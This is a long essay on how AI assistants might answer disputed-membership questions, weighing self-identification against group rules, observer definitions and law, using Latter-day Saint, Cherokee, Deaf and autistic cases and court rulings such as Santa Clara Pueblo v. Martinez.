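# How AI assistants should answer questions about who belongs to a group when membership is disputed

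## What a contested membership question asks

A contested membership question asks whether a person or group belongs to a wider group, where the people who disagree use different tests of belonging. Examples include whether Latter-day Saints are Christians, who is Jewish, who is Cherokee, whether Deaf people are disabled, and whether a given people is a nation. Churches, courts, tribal governments, census offices and scholars have long answered such questions for their own purposes. People now also put them to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, often without saying why they want to know.

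A membership criterion is the test for whether someone belongs to a group. It may be a creed, descent, enrolment on an official roll, a medical diagnosis or the person's own claim to belong. Two people can agree on every fact about a church or a family and still disagree about who is a member, because they apply different criteria.

### One case under several criteria

Joseph Smith founded the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, which many people call the Mormon church, in the United States around 1830. Its nearly 18 million members accept both the Bible and the Book of Mormon as scripture. For most of the church's history, people have argued over whether its members are Christians.

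Mormons are Christians if the criterion is self-identification, the claimant's own statement of what they are. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Are “Mormons” Christian?* (2016) states that members "unequivocally affirm themselves to be Christians". Pew Research Center's *Mormons in America* (2012) reports that 97% of the 1,019 American adults surveyed who described their religion as Mormon called Mormonism a Christian religion.

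Judging by the Nicene Creed leads to the opposite answer. Bishops adopted this statement of faith in 325 and their successors expanded it in 381, and Catholics, Orthodox Christians and most Protestants still accept it. Those who recite it profess that the Son is of one substance with the Father, which Latter-day Saints reject. The press office of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints explains in *Christianity Following Jesus in Word and Deed* that Father, Son and Holy Ghost are one in will and purpose but not literally one being. In the same Pew sample, 94% believed that God the Father and Jesus Christ are separate, physical beings. So almost everyone in the sample claimed the name Christian and held a belief that the creed rules out. Neither side has a fact wrong. The church calls the narrower sense of the word "creedal Christian", and explains that members who call themselves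 Christian do not mean that their beliefs line up perfectly with those of Catholics or evangelicals.

The Catholic Church's criterion is valid baptism. This is a group rule, meaning a criterion set by a body that speaks for the group, though the Vatican speaks for only about half of the world's Christians. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Response to a 'Dubium' on the validity of baptism* (2001) consists of the question whether Latter-day Saint baptism is valid and the answer "Negative", which Pope John Paul II approved.

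The Jesuit theologian Luis Ladaria (2001) explained the reasoning in *The Question of the Validity of Baptism*. He listed four things Catholic doctrine requires for a valid baptism: water, the right form of words, a minister who intends to do what the Church does when it baptises, and a recipient with the right disposition. Latter-day Saints use water and baptise in the name of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, so the rite appears valid. But Ladaria argued that Latter-day Saints use these names to mean three gods who form one divinity, while Catholics mean three persons in one God. From this he inferred that the minister cannot have the required intention, and that the recipient, having learned the same doctrine, is unlikely to have the required disposition.

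Ladaria knew the step needed defending, because Catholic authorities had never treated doctrinal error as enough to void a baptism. They had been generous even to the Arians, whose understanding of the Trinity they considered false. He argued that Latter-day Saint teaching has "a completely different matrix" from Christian doctrine, rather than being a distortion of it. Before 2001 the common practice was to presume these baptisms valid, although Navarrete (2001), in *Response of the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith*, described that practice as neither clear nor uniform. A group can therefore change its rule even though the claimant's own practice has stayed the same.

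The ruling is also narrower than its reputation suggests. Ladaria wrote that it concerns a particular question about baptism and does not judge the church's members. Yet Bharath (2026), in *A Pentagon list overhaul puts Mormon church's Christian identity back*, reported for the Associated Press that the Catholic Church "has long held that Latter-day Saints are not Christian". That claim goes beyond what the Congregation wrote and is hard to reconcile with the earlier presumption of validity. An assistant that repeated the press version would misstate the ruling, even though it named the right body.

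Scholars and survey researchers mostly classify Latter-day Saints as Christians. They use an observer's definition, a criterion that outsiders set in order to describe or count a group. Pew lists the church under Christianity on its website, where *Tradition and Change Among Latter-day Saints in the U.S.* (Leppert, 2026) reports on the church's American members. PRRI (2026), a polling organisation that studies American religion, also includes Latter-day Saints among white Christians. Academics agree less than pollsters do. The historian Jan Shipps argued in the 1980s that Mormonism is a new religious tradition that grew out of Christianity much as Christianity grew out of Judaism.

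Some critics distinguish between criteria for membership. *Is Mormonism Christian?*, by the evangelical Institute for Religious Research, asks whether Mormonism is an "authentic form" of Christianity, not whether it is part of the world religion in the sense that covers any group professing faith in Christ. It judges authenticity by comparing the church's main doctrines with those of what it calls "historic, biblical Christianity". A reader who heard only a "no" from such a critic would miss the distinction between these two questions.

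### What the public thinks

In November 2011, while Mitt Romney, a Latter-day Saint, was running for president, 51% of non-Mormon Americans called the Mormon religion Christian and 32% said it was not, according to Pew Research Center's *Romney’s Mormon Faith Likely a Factor in Primaries* (2011). Pew's *Mormonism Not a Christian Religion* (2007) had found nearly the same split, 52% to 31%. After the election, three in ten Americans still considered the religion non-Christian, according to a Pew release that appears in the International Center for Law and Religion Studies' *Americans Learned Little About the Mormon Faith, But Some Attitudes Have Softened*.

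Christians themselves disagreed in the 2011 survey. Among white evangelicals, 47% called the religion non-Christian and 39% called it Christian, while 62% of white mainline Protestants and 59% of white Catholics called it Christian. The Catholics gave their answers ten years after the Vatican's ruling on baptism, so a group's official rule is a poor guide to how its members use the word.

People who knew more about Mormonism were slightly more likely to call it non-Christian. Pew Research Center found that 35% of those who knew at least something about the religion did so, compared with 29% of those who knew little or nothing. The share was 34% among people who knew a Mormon personally and 30% among those who did not. These gaps are small, but they are evidence against the view that the dispute is a misunderstanding that more information would clear up.

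The wording of a poll affects its results a good deal. When YouGov (2012) asked Americans whether they regarded each of several religious groups as Christian, only 35% said yes for Mormons. But the figures were just 66% for Baptists and 53% for Episcopalians, whose Christianity is hardly in doubt, so the format must account for part of the low figure for Mormons. YouGov's *Most Americans have an unfavorable opinion of the Mormon religion*, from early 2015, again found that 35% said Mormons are Christian, while 36% said they are not. These numbers are good evidence that Americans disagreed at the time, but they are more than a decade old and so are weaker evidence of how Americans divide now.

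### Who counts as an insider

Anthropologists distinguish between emic and etic descriptions, terms that the linguist Kenneth Pike coined in the 1950s from "phonemic" and "phonetic". An emic description uses the categories that a group's members use, while an etic description uses categories that an observer brings from outside, usually to compare groups.

An assistant can't settle whether Latter-day Saints are Christians by preferring the insiders' description, because there are two sets of insiders. Latter-day Saints are insiders to their church, and they say that they are Christians. The evangelicals who exclude them are insiders to Christianity, and they too are describing their own religion in its own terms. Both groups can fairly object to outsiders telling them what their faith is.

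More exact terms remove the ambiguity. The claimant is the person or group whose membership is disputed, here the Latter-day Saints. The wider group is the one the claimant may or may not belong to, here Christianity. Established members are people whose membership nobody in the dispute questions, such as Catholics and Baptists. The Latter-day Saint church also calls them Christians. Its press office writes of "evangelicals or Catholics or other Christians", although, as Ladaria notes, the church teaches that the Catholic Church fell into apostasy in the first centuries and that its sacraments are all invalid.

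With these terms, "what do insiders say?" becomes two questions, what the claimant says and what the established members say. People in the claimant group nearly all give the same answer, while the established members disagree among themselves and have no single body to answer for them.

### Five requests that sound alike

The words "Are Latter-day Saints Christians?" can serve several purposes, and an answer that suits one may be useless for another.

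Often the user wants to classify a third party. For example, a student who has seen a church's name in a textbook wants to know how it relates to other churches. No immediate decision depends on the answer, and the assistant can usually spend a few sentences on the church's creed and how its members describe themselves.

The question is different when users ask about their own membership. Suppose a Latter-day Saint who plans to become a Catholic asks, "Am I already a Christian?" She may be asking about her faith, or she may want to know what the parish will require. Catholic law forbids rebaptising anyone validly baptised in another community, but since 2001 that rule has not covered Latter-day Saints, so she should expect the parish to baptise her. She would not learn this from a paragraph on how sociologists classify her church.

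Researchers who count a population need to apply one criterion to everyone. PRRI's count of white Christians in 2025 includes those who identified as evangelical Protestants (13% of Americans), mainline Protestants (13%), Catholics (12%), Latter-day Saints (2%) and Orthodox Christians (below 1%), for a total of about 40%. Leaving out Latter-day Saints would lower the total by about two points, and changing the definition between years would distort comparisons. For this purpose, using a consistent, openly stated definition matters more than settling the theological dispute.

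Whoever grants a right sets the rule for who is eligible. A person who asks whether they can enrol as a citizen of the Cherokee Nation needs the Nation's enrolment rule, regardless of how they or an anthropologist would describe their identity. Such a rule may apply for only one purpose. Ladaria cites an 1868 Vatican response about isolated Christian communities in Japan, under which priests were to treat a doubtful baptism as valid when the validity of a marriage depended on it. Informal judgments of membership can also harm people. Philip McLemore, a Latter-day Saint who was an Air Force chaplain from 1984 to 2005, told Bharath that superiors passed him over for promotion because of his faith, and that the discrimination came mostly from Christian chaplains and supervisors who did not think Mormon chaplains were Christian.

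A membership question can also arise when someone chooses a label for a table heading, a caption or an entry in a form. In June 2026 the Pentagon cut its list of religious affiliations for service members from more than 200 codes to 31. CBS News' *Pentagon updates religious codes after criticism from Mormons* reports that officials marked 21 of the entries "Christian" (the Associated Press counted 20) and listed the Latter-day Saints without that word. Senator John Curtis of Utah, a member of the church, objected that no government entity should "characterize a faith in a manner that contradicts the religion's own foundational tenets". Three days after issuing the list, the Pentagon removed the word from every entry. The Associated Press' *Pentagon updates list of faith traditions after LDS senators complain* (2026) reports that the department called the labels "redundant and unnecessary".

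The officials could drop the label because chaplains could use the list without it. A writer cannot always drop the label. If someone asks an assistant to sort twenty churches into "Christian" and "other", the assistant must put the Latter-day Saints in one column, with no space to explain why. It therefore needs a default criterion for when it has no room, or no reason, to say which criterion it is using.

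### Wanting in and wanting out

Latter-day Saints call themselves Christian, but some Christians whose own membership is undisputed reject that claim. In other disputes, people reject a group that others place them in. For example, many Deaf people who use sign language regard themselves as a linguistic minority and reject the word "disabled", although disability law in many countries covers them.

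The same group can claim one membership and reject another. The Latter-day Saint church calls itself a Christian church that is "neither Catholic nor Protestant", since it regards itself as a restoration of the original church. A reference work that classified every Western church outside Roman Catholicism as Protestant would accept the Latter-day Saints' claim to be Christian but give them a label they reject. Individuals can also reject a membership that others assign them. Pew Research Center interviewed only people who currently called themselves Mormon, so its sample was unlikely to include people who had grown up in the church and no longer considered themselves members, even if they were still on the church's rolls.

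Who has a stake in the answer depends on whether the claimant wants to join the group or leave it. Someone who wants to join asks established members to share a name, and some of them think the name loses its meaning if they do. Someone who wants to leave usually asks less of other people, but may give up a protection or a benefit. A person could therefore consistently accept a claimant's word about leaving a group and reject it about joining one.

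### The candidate policies

An assistant could follow any of these policies, or different ones for different requests:

- It could practise deference to the claimant, which means taking their word because of who they are and without weighing the matter independently, and so answer that Latter-day Saints are Christians.
- It could apply the group's own rule or, where a state or treaty has set a test for a legal purpose, that legal criterion, once it has decided which body has the authority.
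- It could use an observer's definition, and class Latter-day Saints as Christians because most survey researchers do.
- It could give a criterion-naming answer, which says by whose test the claimant is in or out: Latter-day Saints are Christians by their own account and not by the Nicene Creed.
- It could fit the criterion to the person asking, so that a Catholic priest and a Latter-day Saint teenager might get different answers.
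- It could decline to say whether the claimant belongs, and offer only background about the dispute.

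## The case for letting people say what they are

The simplest policy for an assistant is to take the claimant's word. Its defenders argue that people know their own lives better than strangers do, that refusing to recognise an identity harms the person who holds it, and that treaties and censuses already rely on self-identification. These arguments all have force, but the texts that defenders cite also place limits on self-identification.

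### Authority over one's own life

Philosophers use the term "first-person authority" for the special standing people have when they speak about themselves. If a man says he is in pain or believes in God, others normally accept it without asking for proof. Much of the recent work on this authority concerns gender. In *First-Person Authority over Gender*, Woollard (2026) distinguishes three versions. On the epistemic version, a person's claim is the best evidence others have; on the metaphysical version, the claim can make itself true; and on the ethical version, others have a duty to accept it.

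The philosopher Talia Mae Bettcher made the ethical case in 2009, arguing that accepting people's claims about their gender is part of respecting them as autonomous agents. Her argument allows that people can deceive themselves, since it requires only that overriding someone's account of who they are is normally a failure of respect.

The same reasoning applies to religion. A Latter-day Saint who calls herself a Christian is describing her commitments and how she makes sense of her life. A stranger who corrects her is claiming to judge that life better than she can, usually while knowing very little about it.

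Critics of the purely ethical version think it asks for too little. Gus Turyn, whose argument Woollard discusses, imagines a woman at a bar who misgenders a nonbinary person. After the person corrects her, she uses the right pronouns for the rest of the evening but privately believes that the person is a man. The person could reasonably feel hurt on learning this, even though her behaviour after the correction was faultless. Graham Bex-Priestley objects that an opponent can accept that misgendering causes harm and still insist that speaking the truth matters more. Woollard combines the two points. If respect requires belief as well as good manners, and the person's word is no evidence that the claim is true, then the opponent can fairly complain about being told what to believe.

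Woollard's solution is to treat such claims as acts rather than reports. In communities that accept trans people's claims, she argues, someone who says "I am a woman" is taking up a category, much as people do when they call themselves philosophers, rather than asserting that she meets a list of criteria. The act can fail if the category is incompatible with the person's whole pattern of actions and attitudes, but outsiders can almost never show this because the relevant facts are private and hard even for the person to put into words. Woollard therefore argues that people have strong but "nonabsolute" authority over what they are. Her example of a claim that probably failed is the one made for the attacker who killed five people at a queer nightclub in Colorado Springs in 2022, whose lawyers said days later that their client was nonbinary.

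*Ethical First-Person Authority and The Moral Status of Rejecting* argues for a weaker authority still. It objects that the epistemic version overestimates how reliably people know themselves, and that the ethical version implies an unqualified duty not to reject a person's claim. It proposes that people have a right to recognition when their claim can be defended against objections.

How well this carries over to other groups depends on what kind of claim the person is making. Bettcher distinguishes two senses of self-identity, which *Bedrock Gender* also discusses. Metaphysical self-identity answers the question "What am I?", while existential self-identity concerns who a person really is. First-person authority is strongest for the existential question and much weaker for ancestry. If someone says their great-grandmother was Cherokee, a genealogist or a cousin may know better than they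 do whether that is true, and adopting a label can't change who their ancestors were.

The argument from first-person authority has a gap when people dispute the criterion for membership. A Latter-day Saint has authority over what she believes and whom she worships. Her evangelical critic can accept everything she says about both and still hold that being a Christian requires assent to the doctrine of the Trinity. They disagree about what makes someone a Christian, and her authority over the facts about herself doesn't settle that.

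### What denial does to people

The philosopher Charles Taylor gave the best-known argument from harm in his 1992 essay *The Politics of Recognition*. He argued that people form their identities partly through how others see them, so a society that shows a group a demeaning picture of itself can harm its members. He therefore considered recognition a human need, not just a courtesy. But he thought people work out their identities in dialogue with others, and he did not conclude that others must endorse whatever a person claims. He also argued that a favourable verdict on a culture is worthless if people give it on demand.

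Psychologists have tested part of this argument. In *Where Are You Really From?*, Cheryan and Monin (2005) ran a series of studies with Asian Americans on what they called identity denial, which happens when other members of a group question or overlook someone's membership because that person does not fit their picture of a typical member.

They first showed that the denial happens. Eighty-six White American students rated photographs of men on several traits, including how American each man was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each photograph had an invented name and birthplace. White men described as born in the United States averaged 5.76, African Americans 5.42, Hispanic Americans 4.79 and Asian Americans 4.20. The 25 Asian American students in the study showed the same bias, rating Asian American faces at 3.92 and White American faces at 5.38. Yet in a separate survey, Asian American students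 felt they belonged in America about as much as White students did but, unlike White students, expected other Americans to disagree.

Cheryan and Monin then ran two experiments on how people react. In one, a White experimenter approached students on campus with a questionnaire that asked them to list American television shows from the 1980s, and first asked some of them "Do you speak English?" Asian Americans who had heard the question spent an average of 3.11 minutes on the list, compared with 1.34 minutes for those who had not. The question had no significant effect on White students. Cheryan and Monin interpret the extra effort by Asian Americans as an attempt to prove membership.

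The other experiment involved 43 U.S.-born Asian American students. The experimenter greeted some of them with "Actually, you have to be an American to be in this study." These students later reported taking part in more American practices, such as listening to American music, than the control group did, but not more pride in the country. They were also angrier and more offended. On a scale from −4 to 4, their average rating for feeling offended was −0.80, compared with −2.70 in the control group.

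These effects are real, but the evidence for them is modest. The television experiment had only 46 participants, all recruited on one campus. Even the students who were told they were not American rated their offence below the midpoint of the scale, and they did not differ from the control group in how annoyed, nervous or happy they felt. The harm may also depend on how people interpret the question. Albuja et al. (2019) found that attributing such questions to prejudice was psychologically harmful to the people who face them.

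A more important limit for disputed membership is that these experiments measure only the harm of denying a true claim. The students were legally American, so the experimenter who doubted them was wrong. That harm gives an assistant a good reason to avoid careless denials, but it doesn't show that a claim is true. Established members may also feel hurt when outsiders claim the group's name, and an argument from harm has to count that too.

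Cheryan and Monin suggest asking "What is your ethnic heritage?" instead of "Where are you really from?", because the first question gets the same information without implying that the person is a foreigner. An assistant could follow this advice.

### What treaties and censuses say

Defenders often cite international law. The United Nations Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, which monitors the treaty against racial discrimination, concluded in *General Recommendation 8* (1990) that identification with a racial or ethnic group should rest on the individual's self-identification "if no justification exists to the contrary". The recommendation is a single sentence and gives no examples of a sufficient justification. The Committee has since applied it to statistics. *Ethnicity data for monitoring social and economic rights* records that the Committee advised Norway to let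 people answer anonymously and choose self-identification, while also using other indicators of ethnic diversity.

Article 1(2) of the International Labour Organisation's *Convention concerning Indigenous and Tribal Peoples in Independent Countries* (1989), usually known as Convention 169, makes self-identification "a fundamental criterion" for deciding which groups the treaty covers. This criterion applies to whole groups, not the individuals in them, and it isn't the only one. Under Article 1(1), an indigenous people must also descend from the population that lived in a territory at the time of conquest, colonisation or the drawing of present borders, and must keep some of its own institutions. Article 17 requires governments to stop "persons not belonging to these peoples" from exploiting their customs to obtain land, which would make no sense if anyone could join by saying so.

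Census practice in the United States has moved towards self-identification over the past half century. The 1977 federal standard on race required officials to classify people of mixed race by "the category which most closely reflects the individual's recognition in his community", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). The 1997 revision made self-identification the preferred method, "except in instances where observer identification is more practical".

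The Office of Management and Budget's current standard, *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024), requires agencies to collect race and ethnicity by self-report "wherever possible". Otherwise, they may ask someone who knows the person, match existing records or rely on an observer's judgement. Some public commenters on the draft pointed out that an observer's guess can be the better measure for certain purposes. A researcher studying discrimination, for example, may need to know what race a landlord took someone to be.

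The standard also defines each category. It defines American Indians and Alaska Natives, for example, as people "with origins in any of the original peoples of North, Central, and South America". The government trusts respondents to apply that definition to themselves, but the definition is about origins, not how people feel. A census answer therefore records whether a person says they meet a definition set by others, which supports self-identification less than its defenders usually claim.

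### Deaf and autistic people

Some people who meet the legal and medical definitions of disability reject the label, while others identify as disabled without a clinical diagnosis.

Deaf people who regard themselves as a linguistic minority often write the word with a capital D. They have their own languages, schools, humour and history, and they see deafness as a way of living rather than a loss. The psychologist Harlan Lane argued in 2002 that calling this community disabled was inaccurate and dangerous, because it encouraged surgeons to operate on healthy deaf children.

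American law counts Deaf people as disabled even if they reject the word. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), a person has a disability if they have a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, have a record of such an impairment, or are regarded by others as having one. The statute lists hearing as a major life activity and disregards the benefit of hearing aids and cochlear implants. No part of the definition depends on what people call themselves, and the last part depends entirely on how others see them. A Deaf woman who doesn't call herself disabled can therefore still demand an interpreter in hospital, though the Act doesn't require anyone to accept an accommodation they don't want.

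An audiologist, by contrast, measures the quietest sounds a person can hear and grades the hearing loss in decibels, whatever language the person uses at home. The social model of disability, which British disabled activists developed in the 1970s, separates impairment from disability. Being unable to hear is an impairment, and disability is the disadvantage that society adds, for instance by holding a meeting without an interpreter. On this view, a deaf woman may be disabled at a bank that has no interpreter but not at a Deaf club, where people sign.

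Some Deaf organisations accept describing deaf people as both disabled and a linguistic minority. The World Federation of the Deaf argued in a 2018 position paper that deaf people belong to linguistic minorities and also have rights under disability law. The United Nations disability convention supports this view, since article 30 protects sign languages and Deaf culture. An assistant that told a user "Deaf people are not disabled" based on self-identification would therefore misrepresent part of the community and could lead someone to overlook a legal right.

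Some adults diagnose themselves as autistic. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual requires persistent difficulties with social communication, at least two kinds of restricted or repetitive behaviour, signs from early in life and significant impairment. Clinicians judge whether a person meets these criteria, but many people never see one. More than 200,000 people in England were waiting for an autism assessment in 2025, and clinicians overlooked autistic women for decades. An assistant should not treat someone who has never been assessed the same as someone whom a clinician has assessed and found not to be autistic.

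Research partly supports people who diagnose themselves as autistic. T. A. M. McDonald found in 2020 that self-diagnosed and formally diagnosed adults reported similar experiences of stigma, self-esteem and quality of life. A 2025 study by Sarah Banker, Xiaosi Gu and colleagues in *Nature Mental Health* is more discouraging. They compared clinically diagnosed adults with adults recruited online who scored high on a questionnaire about autistic traits. The online group reported as many traits as the diagnosed group but more social anxiety, and behaved differently in a game that simulated social interaction. Among the diagnosed adults, self-ratings did not correspond to clinicians' ratings. The study is only indirect evidence about self-diagnosis, because scoring high on a questionnaire is different from reading about autism for years and concluding that you are autistic. But it does suggest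 that self-report and clinical observation measure partly different things.

The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people with a qualifying impairment whether or not they have a diagnosis, but an employer may ask for medical documentation when the need for an accommodation isn't obvious. A self-diagnosed worker may therefore be entitled to an accommodation but unable to prove it.

The case for deferring to people is stronger when only the wording is at stake. Lorcan Kenny and colleagues surveyed 3,470 people in the United Kingdom in 2016 and found that a large share of autistic adults endorsed "autistic", while professionals were much more likely to favour "person with autism". The respondents did not agree on one term, so the survey supports using a default term for people in general and an individual's own choice when it is known. Using someone's preferred term takes other people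 almost no effort and leaves open whether that person meets the clinical criteria.

### False claims and a count that nearly doubled

The case for self-identification is weakest when a label brings benefits and records can show who qualifies. In Canada, several prominent people have been accused of falsely claiming Indigenous identity. In 2024 a Nunavut court sentenced Karima Manji to three years in prison for fraud. She had enrolled her twin daughters as Inuit by falsely stating that an Inuk woman was their birth mother, and the daughters then received more than 150,000 Canadian dollars in funding meant for Inuit students.

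A defender of self-identification can set this case aside because Manji lied about a birth, and first-person authority covers only sincere claims. Self-identification is harder to defend when people sincerely repeat a family story about a Native ancestor who never existed, because a university that gives them a post reserved for Indigenous scholars has still passed over somebody else. The University of Saskatchewan commissioned a report from Jean Teillet, a Métis lawyer, after doubts arose about one of its professors. In 2022 she advised universities to stop relying on self-identification alone, and that year the university adopted a policy requiring proof for positions and awards reserved for Indigenous people.

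Nobody checks the answers people give about their race in the American census, and individuals have almost nothing at stake in them. The number of people who reported that they were American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or together with another race, rose from 5.2 million in 2010 to 9.7 million in 2020. Births cannot explain an increase of that size in ten years. About four fifths of the growth came from people who reported more than one race, as the number who reported no other race rose only from 2.9 million to 3.7 million.

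The form and the coding had also changed. The 2020 census gave people who ticked "White" or "Black" a line to write their origins, and the Census Bureau recorded up to 200 characters of each answer, up from 30. Someone who ticked "White" and wrote "Irish, German, Cherokee" could now enter the Native count because of the last word. The Bureau attributed part of the increase to these changes, so the figure is not evidence of four million new claims, let alone false ones.

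The Office of Management and Budget has found other signs that the design of a form affects how people report their identity. Its advisers worried that an alphabetical list would lead hurried respondents to tick "American Indian" because they saw the word "American". When testers added a note that people "may report more than one group", fewer people did so. The 2024 standard will probably raise the count further, because it drops an earlier requirement that a person maintain "tribal affiliation or community attachment". The Office says the standard is not meant to measure tribal enrolment, so an assistant that gave 9.7 million as the number of tribal citizens would be wrong.

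### From gender to race

Accepting people's authority over their gender raises the question of why they should lack it over their race. The philosopher Rebecca Tuvel's *In Defense of Transracialism*, published in the journal *Hypatia* in 2017, argues that the considerations that support accepting trans people's decisions to change sex also support accepting a decision to change race. Her main example is Rachel Dolezal, who had white parents but lived as a Black woman and led a local chapter of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation.

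Tuvel argued mostly by answering objections. One objection was that Dolezal did not grow up experiencing racism. Tuvel replied that trans women may not have grown up experiencing sexism, and that this does not disqualify them. Another was that race depends on ancestry. She answered that societies decide how much ancestry matters and could decide otherwise. She compared changing race to converting to Judaism, since a sincere convert can join a people without descending from it. The comparison also limits her conclusion, because a convert needs the community's acceptance. Tuvel held that a successful change of identity requires both self-identification and a society willing to recognise it.

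More than 800 people signed an open letter asking the journal to retract the article, arguing mainly that it neglected the work of Black and trans scholars. The journal did not retract it. Robin Dembroff and Dee Payton gave a more substantive reply in 2020, arguing that racial inequality accumulates across generations, through lost wealth, housing and schooling, in a way that inequality between men and women does not. In their view, the category "Black" in America identifies people who have inherited that inequality and to whom society owes repair, and it would no longer do so if anyone could opt in.

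This is a good reason to treat the two cases differently, but it depends on what a category is for and whether accepting the claimant's word serves that purpose. Defenders of self-identification who accept that test for race must apply it to every other group too, which makes self-identification the right criterion for some purposes instead of a general rule.

The debate on gender leads to a similar conclusion. Bex-Priestley compares gender to names, which people can mostly choose for themselves. Woollard replies that even a claim to a name can fail. For example, people outside the Deaf community cannot adopt a sign name, the sign that identifies a person in sign language, unless a member of the community gives them one.

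### How to address people and what they are owed

Defenders' general reply to the hard cases is that self-identification governs how others should address and describe a person, but does not decide who gets a scholarship, a vote in a tribal election or a place on a medical register. Similarly, under the American race standard, agencies should record what people say they are, but the categories may not serve as "determinants of eligibility" for any federal programme. An assistant that followed this rule would call a user autistic if he called himself autistic, but would still tell him that his university may want a clinician's report before granting extra time in exams.

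The reply works for many requests, and it explains why a false claim to a scholarship does not refute the practice of taking people at their word in conversation. But it assumes that using a label can be separated from gaining benefits, and some labels bring benefits as soon as a person uses them. A novelist who describes herself as Indigenous gains an audience and a right to speak for others without making any formal application.

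Counts of people's answers also affect what groups receive, even when no individual gains from ticking a box. In September 2026, *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (Wang, 2026) reported a proposal to stop asking about race, as part of changes that would reshape voting maps. *Tribal Leaders Push Back on Proposed Census Changes* (Sobotta, 2026) reported that more than 500 tribal leaders attended an online consultation on the plan, and Brookings' *The Trump administration wants to eliminate census questions on race* warns that Native Americans would lose rights and funding. The questions could still disappear from the 2030 census, according to *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline* (Contreras, 2026).

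The reply is least useful for the questions people most often ask an assistant, which are about somebody else. When a student asks an assistant whether Latter-day Saints are Christians, neither of them is talking to a Latter-day Saint. A rule about courtesy can require the assistant to use the church's proper name and avoid insulting its members. But if the assistant answers "yes" only out of courtesy, it is like Turyn's woman at the bar, using the right words without a reason to think them true, and the student will take the answer as a statement of fact.

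## The case for the group's own rules and the law

An assistant could rely on the group's answer instead of the claimant's. On this view, belonging is a relation between a person and other people, like being someone's employee, so one side cannot establish it alone. A man may sincerely think of himself as a member of a chess club, but he is a member only if the club has admitted him.

### Why a group may decide

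The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz defended a version of this view in their 1990 essay *National Self-Determination*, arguing that people belong to nations, tribes and religious groups partly because other members recognise them as belonging. Kim TallBear, an anthropologist and a citizen of the Sisseton-Wahpeton Oyate, makes a similar point about Native identity, which she says depends on which people claim you as well as which people you claim.

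In October 2018, Senator Elizabeth Warren published a DNA test as evidence that she had a Native American ancestor. Chuck Hoskin Jr., then the Cherokee Nation's secretary of state, took this view when he replied that DNA tests are useless for determining tribal citizenship. His objection holds even if Warren had such an ancestor, because no tribe had enrolled her.

The argument from collective self-determination is that outsiders should respect the group's answer because a people that can't decide who votes in its elections doesn't really govern itself. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the philosopher Michael Walzer called membership the first good that people in a community distribute to one another, and argued that communities need some control over admission to keep their character. About 1.5 million people reported being Cherokee in the 2020 American census, far more than all the Cherokee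 tribes had enrolled. If reporting Cherokee identity were enough to vote in tribal elections, the newcomers could outvote the existing citizens on land, schools and the tribal budget.

This argument is strongest for the things a group hands out, such as votes, offices and shares in common land. It gives the group less authority over how other people use a word in conversation. It also requires a body that can speak for the group. Christianity has no such body. The Cherokee have three governments with different rules, so someone can qualify under one and not another. The Cherokee Nation enrols anyone who can prove descent from a person on its base roll, while the United Keetoowah Band generally requires one-quarter Cherokee ancestry and the Eastern Band one-sixteenth.

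### A mother's marriage and the Pueblo's roll

Lawyers who defend tribal control of membership usually start with *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1978. Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo, a tribe in northern New Mexico. In 1939 the Pueblo's council passed an ordinance that admitted the children of men who married outside the tribe but not the children of women who did. Martinez married a Navajo man in 1941, so the ordinance excluded their children. It also barred naturalisation, so her husband could not join and bring the children in with him.

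The children grew up on the reservation and spoke Tewa, the Pueblo's language. The trial judge found that Martinez's daughter Audrey and others like her were culturally, "for all practical purposes, Santa Claran Indians". But they could not vote in tribal elections, hold secular office or inherit their mother's home, and they would have no right to stay on the reservation after she died.

The mother and daughter sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which bars tribes from denying anyone equal protection of their laws. The trial judge ruled for the Pueblo. He reasoned that its people should choose which traditions to keep, partly because they "must live with the decision every day". The appeals court reversed his ruling because it considered the ordinance a poor way to identify who was emotionally and culturally Santa Claran.

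The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court, holding that the Pueblo was immune from the suit and that Congress had provided only one remedy in federal court, habeas corpus, which lets people detained by a tribe challenge their detention. It did not decide whether the ordinance was fair or complied with the Act. Complaints about anything other than detention had to go to the tribe's own institutions. Congress could still authorise federal suits over those complaints, but it has not done so.

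In a footnote, Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that a tribe's right to define its membership "for tribal purposes" is central to its existence as an independent political community. That phrase limits what an assistant can infer from the case. If a user asks whether Audrey Martinez had a right to vote in the Pueblo, the assistant should say that she was not a member. But the Court didn't rule that she was not Santa Claran in culture or ancestry, and the only judge who heard the evidence at trial thought she was culturally Santa Claran.

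Justice Byron White dissented because the Pueblo's council both made and judged its laws, so sending Martinez back to the council left her rights in the hands of the people she accused of violating them. Skenandore (2002), in *Revisiting Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez*, defends the tribe's side from an Oneida woman's perspective. She argues that sovereignty outweighs the claim to equal rights because controlling membership helps preserve a cultural identity. This is a serious argument, but it is less well suited to the Santa Clara ordinance, which dated only from 1939 and excluded some children who spoke the language while admitting the children of male members whether or not they spoke it.

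### The Freedmen and the treaties of 1866

The Cherokee and the Muscogee (Creek) are two of five tribes in what is now Oklahoma that once held Black people in slavery. After the American Civil War, both signed treaties with the United States that abolished slavery and gave the freed people and their descendants the rights of native citizens. Around 1900 a federal commission registered the tribes' members on the Dawes Rolls, putting people "by blood" on one list and the formerly enslaved and their families, known as Freedmen, on another. Many tribal enrolment rules still depend on those lists.

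In 2007 Cherokee voters limited citizenship to people with an ancestor listed by blood, which removed about 2,800 Freedmen descendants. The vote did not settle who belongs, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2017) ruled in *Cherokee Nation v. Nash* that the 1866 treaty guarantees the descendants "all the rights of native Cherokees", including citizenship. Judge Thomas Hogan wrote that the Nation could go on defining itself so long as it did so "equally and evenhandedly", as WGBH's *Judge Rules That Cherokee Freedmen Have Right To Tribal Citizenship* (2017) reports. Under the ruling, the Nation may change its rules for everyone, but it may not exclude Freedmen descendants while keeping other Cherokees in the same position.

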